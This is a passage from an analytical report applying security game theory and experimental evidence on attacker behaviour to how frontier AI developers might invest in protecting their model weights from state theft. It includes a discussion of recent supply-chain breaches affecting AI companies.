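Bachrach and colleagues therefore find an equilibrium in which each defender chooses its security level at random. If security costs 1 per unit and attacks cannot spread, each defender picks a level between 0 and 1, with probability *s*² of picking *s* or less. For example, a defender that buys 0.5 has a 25% chance of being the safer of the two and keeping its asset. Otherwise the attacker strikes it, and it keeps the asset one time in three. It therefore expects to keep 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5, which equals what it spent.

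Every level in the range gives the same net payoff of zero, so the defenders' expected losses and spending together equal the full value of their assets. If neither had bought any security, one would have lost its asset and the other would have kept an asset worth 1. Bachrach and colleagues call the price of anarchy unbounded because they divide the best total payoff by an equilibrium payoff of zero. Measured by total costs, as in the earlier examples, it is only 2 when attacks cannot spread, because the defenders lose or spend 2 in equilibrium, compared with 1 at best.

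The next table uses their formulas, still with a cost of 1 per unit.

| Chance of spread | Average security of each defender in equilibrium | Best level for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Contagion reduces what the defenders spend, because being safer than the other defender gives less protection when the attack can spread. It also raises the best level of spending once the chance of spread is above 0.5. Actual spending and the best level move closer together, but the defenders still spend too much. One passage in the paper gives the best total spending without contagion as about 0.6, which conflicts with the paper's theorem. Adding defenders makes the competition stronger. Without contagion, average security rises from 0.67 with two defenders to 0.79 with three.

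Bachrach and colleagues contrast an attacker that can compare defences with attacks that strike at random. When attacks are random, a defender cannot divert them, and it tends to spend too little because it ignores the benefit its security brings to others. The usual advice for contagious attacks is therefore to subsidise security, but Bachrach and colleagues favour a tax if the attacker can compare defences.

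Their own example with fixed steps shows that this advice does not always hold. Defenders can buy zero, one or two units of security, and the payoffs assume that contagion is certain. If a unit costs between about 0.15 and 0.21, both defenders buy two units, although one each would be best. If it costs between 0.5 and 0.625, one each is still best, but both may buy none. Security for AI developers also comes in large and expensive steps, so the second case may be more relevant.

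### Experiments on networks

In the models above, damage can pass from any defender to any other. Lou and colleagues also study networks in which a defender may own many targets and damage spreads only along particular links. An attack on one target spreads to each of its neighbours with a set *cascade probability*, and can then spread to their neighbours in the same way.

The researchers simulated three kinds of artificial network, each with 64 targets: a regular grid, a network with links placed at random, and a network with a few highly connected hubs, as many real networks have. They varied the cascade probability and the number of defenders, from a single owner of everything to a separate owner for each target. A program divided the targets so that few links crossed from one owner to another. The researchers approximated the equilibria by letting each defender in turn switch to its best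 response, and repeated the process from many random starting points.

When the cascade probability was low, between 0.1 and 0.3, the main problem was that defenders invested too much. Dividing the network among a few defenders made little difference, but welfare fell sharply with many defenders and was lowest when every target had its own. In one grid with a cascade probability of 0.1, a single owner would have protected nothing, while 64 separate owners protected everything, as in the race without contagion.

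When the cascade probability was high, the main problem was under-investment, and it was worst with an intermediate number of defenders. A defender with several targets gains little by pushing the attacker to a neighbouring target if the damage is likely to spread back. The most important targets to protect were often central ones on the borders between defenders, where each defender had too little reason to invest in protecting them. With 64 defenders, the results were often close to the best possible, probably because competition to avoid a direct attack was strong enough to offset the temptation to rely on others.

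The results differed on parts of three real power grids. When there were many defenders, over-investment was the main problem there, even if the links were fairly strong. With fewer defenders, the results were usually close to the best possible. *Multi-Defender security games on networks* (Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford, 2014), an earlier paper with two of the same researchers, also found that defenders tended to protect too much, even when their protection significantly helped others.

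The shape of the network can matter as much as the strength of its links. The AI industry has a handful of frontier developers, each with many connected systems, so it is closer to four defenders with 16 targets each than to 64 separate defenders. In the artificial networks, strong links led to serious under-investment when the number of defenders was in this range. In the power grids, the same number of defenders did fairly well.

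### What AI developers share

Frontier developers rely on many of the same suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large computing contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Both also depend on Nvidia chips, as Parekh's *AI* (2026) notes. They use the same data contractors and free software libraries. Staff also move between developers and may take detailed knowledge of a former employer's defences.

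Some of these links may weaken. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that Anthropic wants to rely less on cloud providers and has discussed leasing a data centre directly. Doing so would reduce the risk from sharing a host with other developers, but Anthropic would have to do more of the security work itself.

A breach in March 2026 showed how far damage can spread through suppliers. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and used it to get into LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI models. The group added code to LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys, and the infected versions were available for about 40 minutes. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) estimates the number affected but describes the figure as a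 reconstruction that still needs independent checking. Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business may have been among those affected.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers and mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI began an investigation. The breach did not require weak defences at any of the three developers.

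Two months later, malicious code in another free library, TanStack, reached OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. At OpenAI, it infected two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from the company's code repositories. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it found no evidence of damage to its production systems or theft of its intellectual property. The company had begun introducing stronger controls after an earlier incident, but the two devices did not yet have them. OpenAI thinks that attackers increasingly target shared software instead of any single company.

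The attack spread further at Mistral, where it led to the publication of infected versions of the company's own software packages. One of them stole credentials from the computers of people who used it. Mistral (2026) traced the attack to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

A supplier that several developers share can expose their confidential information without any attack. In 2025, the data contractor Scale AI left documents about projects for Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone with the link, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document*.

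Mistral's experience most closely resembles the models of Kunreuther and Heal and of Bachrach and colleagues, because an infection at one company put others at risk. The Mercor breach is more like an attack on a central target in the networks of Lou and colleagues, from which damage can spread to several owners at once. But in their model, each target belongs to one defender, and each defender cares about its own losses. Mercor and the volunteers and small companies behind free software are separate defenders, and would bear only a small part of what a frontier developer might lose.

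These incidents show that the links exist, but not how much they endanger model weights. The thieves took credentials and perhaps training secrets, and there is no public evidence that they reached the weights of a frontier model. Nobody has estimated the probability that a breach at a cloud host, a contractor or a software library would let a state steal a developer's weights. Without such estimates, the network experiments cannot show whether AI developers would spend too much or too little on security.

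### A common supplier in the running example

Suppose that A, B and C all keep their models with the same cloud host, and that an attack on the host would succeed with probability 0.2 and give the state all three models. If the models' total value is the sum of their separate values, 230, the state's expected gain from attacking the host is 46. If the state can make only one attack, it still chooses A, where its expected gain is 50.

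After A hardens, the state attacks the common host instead of B. The state's gain falls by only 4, compared with 10 without the host. Hardening reduces A's expected loss by 30 instead of 50, because the host also holds A's model and A still expects to lose 20. If B and C then harden too, the state's gain stays at 46, whereas without the host it would have fallen to 20.

The host matters less if the models are duplicates. The state would then value the stolen models at 100 in total and gain only 20 from attacking the host, so it would still switch to attacking B when A hardened.

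The host's security can be difficult to improve even when the host is the obvious weakness. Suppose the models' values add up, all three developers have hardened, and a measure at the host would cut an attack's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1. The measure would save A 10, B 8 and C 5. If it cost 15, no developer would pay for it alone, although it would save the three of them 23 in total. The host would also have little reason to pay, unless its customers could make it bear some of their losses.

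The developers may not agree that the host should be safer. If only A has hardened, the same measure at the host would lead the state to attack B, which yields 40. A and C would be better off, but B's expected loss would rise from 16 to 40. B would be better off if the host stayed as it was until B had improved its own defences.

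## What the attacker sees and how it chooses

Most of the calculations so far assume that the state sees how well each developer defends itself and attacks where its expected gain is highest. A real intelligence service has incomplete and sometimes outdated information about a company's security, and its officials may not choose the best target even when their information is good.

### Defending against an attacker who may not be watching

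Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, against a single attack, a planner who doesn't know whether the state can see the defences can use the same plan in either case. This holds as long as a resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group.

The levelled defence of the three invented developers shows why. A state that cannot observe coverage has to guess it, and in equilibrium it guesses correctly. If the planner left one developer more attractive than the others, the state would expect this and attack there, and the planner would want to move coverage to that developer. The levelled defence sets coverage at 0.62 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.25 for C. The state then gains 37.6 wherever it attacks, so it is willing to choose at random. The state's attack probabilities must also leave the planner with no reason to move coverage. If the planner loses what the state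 gains, these probabilities are 0.24 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.47 for C.

The planner should choose the same coverage whether or not the state can see it, but may do worse when the state cannot. Suppose the theft of any model does equal harm. If the defences are visible, the planner can steer the state to A, where theft succeeds 38% of the time. A state that cannot see the defences attacks each developer a third of the time in equilibrium and succeeds 53% of the time overall.

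Korzhyk and colleagues also show what can happen when a resource has to protect its whole group of targets. In their example, one patrol must guard either the first two targets together or the last two together. The attacker never wants to strike the last two. Of the first two, one is sensitive, and the defender can easily tolerate an attack on the other. If the attacker can watch the patrol, the patrol should spend half its time guarding the last two, because guarding the first two more would send the attacker to the sensitive target. The defender's expected payoff is then 9.5. If the attacker sees nothing, the defender cannot influence its choice this way, so the patrol stays with the first two, the attacker strikes the sensitive target, and the defender gets −2. Hardening a shared cloud host might create a similar problem, because it would protect every customer at once. Such cases seem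 rare, however. In random games with one attack, the best visible defence failed to be an equilibrium strategy less than 6% of the time, even without the condition.

With several attacks, the result can fail even if every resource protects only one target. In another of their examples, one patrol guards three targets against an attacker with two attacks. The defender loses 11 from an attack on the first target, or 10 if the patrol is there. It loses 3 from an attack on either of the others, or nothing if the patrol is there. If the attacker watches the patrol first, the patrol should spend two thirds of its time at the first target, just enough to make the attacker willing to strike the other two. The defender's expected loss is then 5. If the attacker sees nothing, the patrol prevents more loss at the other two targets, so it leaves the first one unguarded. The attacker strikes the first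 target and one of the others, and the expected loss rises to 12.5.

A planner may also be unsure whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the defence that is best against a watching attacker remains an equilibrium strategy however likely it is that the attacker is watching. This result assumes that there is only one attack, and that a resource able to protect a group of targets can also protect any subset of that group. They have no general answer for several attacks, which is the more likely case for a leading state.

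### Attackers with a limited view

An attacker may also see the defences only imperfectly. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study followers who learn a leader's strategy from a limited number of observations. They prove that if the game is not zero-sum and the leader's best commitment is to randomise, that commitment is not robust to such a follower.

The two-by-two game that illustrated the value of commitment shows the problem. The leader did best by playing top with probability 2/3, the highest probability at which the follower would still play right. Suppose the follower sees only ten past moves and takes the share of tops among them as the true probability. It will see seven or more tops 56% of the time and wrongly play left. The leader then averages 2.55, compared with 3.67 against a fully informed follower. If the leader played top only half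 the time, the follower would make this mistake less often, and the leader would average 3.16. A leader facing a poorly informed follower should therefore choose probabilities some distance from the point at which the follower would switch.

People with little information also make a more systematic error. They tend to start by assuming that all possibilities are equally likely and then adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) tested six defences on 218 people, who played 2,960 games under four levels of observation. A defence that allowed for both anchoring and imprecise choices earned significantly more than the existing methods. Anchoring seemed to matter at every level of observation.

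Anchoring could lead a state to keep targeting A after A hardens. Suppose the state's estimate of each developer's coverage is a weighted average of the true figure and the mean across all three developers, which is 0.57 after A hardens. If the mean has a weight of more than about 70%, the state still thinks A is the best target, although its true gain from attacking A is only 20.

### Hardening that the state does not notice

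A's hardening reduces total theft by 30 if the state doesn't notice it and by 10 if the state notices and moves to B. If the state notices with probability *s*, hardening therefore reduces expected total theft by 30 − 20*s* and A's own expected loss by 30 + 20*s*. At *s* = 0.25, these reductions are 25 and 35.

The state's choice depends on what it suspects as well as what it observes. If it thinks that A has hardened with probability *h*, it expects to gain 50 − 30*h* from attacking A, and it switches to B once *h* is above one third. A could therefore divert the state by convincingly pretending to have hardened. This would reduce the state's gain by 10, as much as visible hardening does, and A would spend almost nothing. But the other developers could bluff too, and a state that knew this would presumably give little weight to any company's claims about its own security.

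The state may discover A's hardening only when an attack fails. Suppose it makes one attempt a year, each developer replaces its model every year with one of the same value, and a failed attempt reveals A's new defences. The saving is 30 in the first year. There is a 0.8 chance that the first attempt fails and the state moves to B, so the expected saving falls to 14 in the second year. It falls to 10.8 in the third and soon settles at 10. Compared with hardening that the state notices immediately, the delay saves an extra 25 in total.

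A failed attempt may reveal much less than this, because half of all attempts on A failed before it hardened. Suppose that the state at first puts the chance that A has hardened at 10% and learns only whether each attempt succeeds. A failure is 1.6 times as likely if A has hardened, so each one multiplies the odds that it has by 1.6. The state's estimate rises above one third only after four failures in a row. If A has hardened, the chance of this is 41%, so after four years the state is probably still attacking A. Real intruders can usually also see how far they got and what stopped them, so displacement would probably come sooner.

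Hardening also helps less when the state can keep trying for the same model, even if it never switches to another developer. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts on A succeeds is 94% before A hardens and 59% afterwards. Hardening cuts a single attempt's chance of success by three fifths, but it cuts the chance of losing the model within four attempts by less than two fifths. A developer that detects the first attempt and closes the route it used would face a lower risk than this.

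### Quantal response

An attacker who sees the defences perfectly may still not attack the best target. The usual model of such an attacker is *quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed for games in 1995. The attacker chooses better targets more often but not always, and a mistake becomes less likely as its cost rises. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is the attack gain at target *i*, the attacker chooses that target with probability

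*q<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*λg<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *e*<sup>*λg<sub>k</sub>*</sup>,

where the sum runs over all the targets. The number *λ* is the attacker's precision. At zero, it chooses completely at random. As *λ* grows, its choices approach those of an attacker who always picks the best target.

Only the differences between gains affect the relative odds of attack. With a precision of 0.1, a target that offers 10 more than another is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely to be attacked.

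| | Attack gain before | Probability before | Attack gain after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.67 | 20 | 0.09 |
| B | 40 | 0.24 | 40 | 0.67 |
| C | 30 | 0.09 | 30 | 0.24 |

The state's average gain falls from 45.8 to 35.8 when A hardens, so the saving is still 10. This happens because the gains are evenly spaced, so the best, second-best and worst targets are each worth 10 less than before, and the state chooses among them with the same probabilities. With other numbers, the saving would depend on the precision.

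The displacement share is one half instead of two thirds. Hardening saves 10, but it would have saved 20 if the state had kept attacking A with probability 0.67.

| Precision | Probability of attacking A before it hardens | Saving if the probabilities stayed the same | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 15.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 20.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 26.0 | 0.62 |
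| No mistakes | 1 | 30 | 0.67 |

If the state makes mistakes, hardening can raise its average gain. Suppose only B hardens, cutting an attack's chance of success there to 0.2. The state's average gain rises from 45.8 to 46.7, because it wastes fewer attacks on B and attacks A instead. A can also harden too much in the same way. Cutting the chance of success at A from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the state's average gain from 35.8 to 36.4.

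These increases depend on treating every departure from the best target as a mistake. But the state might choose B for a reason its valuation leaves out, such as an agent it has already recruited there. Hardening B then removes an option the state wanted, and the state is worse off even if its measured gain rises.

### Experiments with human attackers

Researchers have tested these models with an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. The player chooses one of eight gates to attack, three of which have guards. For each gate, the screen shows the probability that it has a guard, the points for a successful attack and the points lost by getting caught.

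*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The experiment used seven sets of payoffs with ten defences for each, and at least 80 people played each combination. One defence assumed a perfectly rational attacker and came from the algorithm behind ARMOR, the airport's program. The quantal-response defence earned significantly more than that one in six of the seven sets.

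The perfect-rationality defence did badly with the first set of payoffs because it made all eight gates almost equally attractive and relied on the attacker to break the tie in the defender's favour. An attack on the defender's preferred gate would have given the defender an average of 2.7 points, but only 23% of players chose that gate. Another 36% chose a gate that was guarded only 7% of the time, where the defender averaged −4.0. Across all players' choices, the defender averaged about −1.6 with this defence and 0.2 with the quantal-response one.

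Across all the games, 67% of choices differed from the perfect-rationality prediction. That figure overstates how badly people played, because a player loses almost nothing by choosing a different gate when the gates have nearly equal expected payoffs. These choices are still a serious problem for the defender, whose losses can differ greatly between such gates. The usual remedy is to change coverage slightly to break the tie, but this may not help because these players did not reliably notice small differences.

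The players did respond to large changes in coverage. The quantal-response defence raised coverage at the weakly guarded gate from 7% to 18%, and the share of players who attacked that gate fell from 36% to 6%. Coverage at another gate fell from 36% to 21%, and the share who attacked it rose from 1% to 30%. Coverage changed at other gates too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hardening one target, but it is direct evidence that human attackers switch targets in response to defences they can see.

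*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, presents MATCH, a defence designed to avoid predicting the attacker's choices. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from its best target. In the version tested, the defender never loses more from such a departure than the attacker does. For example, if two targets are equally good for the attacker, it loses nothing by switching between them, so the defender must lose nothing from the switch either.

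In total, 363 people played 8,823 games. In 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than the quantal-response defence in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. Quantal response failed to fit the players' choices in 83 of the 100. Pita and colleagues then took 15 of the sets that MATCH had won and estimated a separate precision for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, and MATCH still won 8 and lost none. This selection favoured MATCH, but the wide range of estimates suggests that a precision measured in one game may be a poor guide to another.

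*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) kept the quantal-response formula but replaced the expected gain with a simpler score. The score is a weighted sum of a target's coverage, the reward for success and the penalty for failure, with estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 respectively. Ten extra percentage points of coverage deterred players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. This model fitted the choices in 51 of the 100 sets from the MATCH experiments, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

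They tested the resulting defence in 22 new sets of payoffs. In this table, a win or loss means a statistically significant difference.

| Players | Compared with | Wins | No clear difference | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
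| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | Perfect-rationality defence | 19 | 3 | 0 |

The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. Their choices had an estimated precision of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, but the defence that assumes a perfectly rational attacker still did worse on average in all 22 sets. This is the best available evidence that intelligence training does not make people perfect maximisers.

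The rewards in these games went up to 10 points. If 10 points correspond to A's value of 100, a precision of 0.1 in the running example is equivalent to 1 in the experiments, slightly higher than the experts' precision. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring model is a quite different model of human choice, but the experts' weights in it give similar results. With no penalty for failure, they imply a saving of 9.9 when A hardens and a displacement share of 0.49, or about half.

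### What evaluations of deployed programs measured

The programs that schedule patrols at airports, on flights and in ports have produced much weaker evidence about attackers. The Los Angeles police could count checkpoints and the offences found at them, and researchers could simulate attacks on the schedules. Kim and colleagues estimate that the deployed systems have saved the US government more than $100 million. This figure is evidence that the systems use staff and equipment more efficiently, but it doesn't show how many attacks they prevented or how attackers chose their targets.

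A lack of attacks would be little proof that protection works, because serious attacks are so rare. An unprotected airport with a 5% chance of an attack each year would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without one. Even if attacks clearly fell, nobody could tell from one airport's or port's records whether attackers had given up or gone elsewhere. An AI developer that sees fewer intrusions after improving its security has the same problem. Only someone who could compare attempts across all the developers could tell whether the state had moved to another one.

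Researchers cannot easily fill the gap with field experiments, because these take a lot of time and are hard for the agencies to organise. The laboratory games therefore remain the main evidence about how attackers choose.

### From players to a state agency

Yang and colleagues' players took an average of 28 minutes to play 40 games, or about 42 seconds per choice, and earned an average bonus of $1.45. A state may plan an operation for months, with many analysts checking one another's work, which should make its choices more precise, particularly when one target is clearly better than another. The experts' higher precision supports this, although they too were individuals playing a short game.

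A state also has to estimate every coverage and payoff, which the players could read from the screen. Its mistakes may come more from bad information than from bad choices. More analysis may not help much if the analysts all rely on the same outdated report about B's security.

The players also had to attack some gate, so the experiments are evidence about how attackers shift between targets, but not about whether hardening deters them from attacking at all.

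Quantal response treats departures from the best target as random, with a new draw for each attack. A state's departures are more likely to persist from one attack to the next. One ministry may want a model that is good at biology, another may want to avoid a diplomatic crisis, and an agency may prefer a developer where it already has access. *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games* (Cui and John, 2014) compares models of attackers with several goals using more than 25,000 games. Each player in those games weighs the goals alone, whereas a government's choice may depend on which ministry prevails.

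Random and persistent departures affect developers differently. With a precision of 0.1, a quantal-response attacker that made ten attempts on the original defences would strike A about seven times, B twice and C once. A state with a lasting preference for B would strike B all ten times, so hardening A would achieve nothing. Persistent preferences are better modelled as uncertainty about the state's valuations than as mistakes.

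Internal politics could also make an agency too cautious. If officials suffer more for a failed operation than they benefit from a successful one, they may avoid a well-defended developer even when its model is worth the risk. The online workers were similarly averse to coverage. A cautious agency would turn away from A sooner if A strengthened its defenses, but it might also be easier to deter from attacking any developer.

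Research on repeated attacks has focused on crimes such as poaching, in which rangers change their patrols from time to time and poachers respond to what they see. Poachers strike often enough for rangers to collect data and adjust their model of the attacker. A state makes far fewer attempts to steal a frontier model. It learns something from each attempt, but developers may learn only from the ones they detect, and they may never detect the successful ones.
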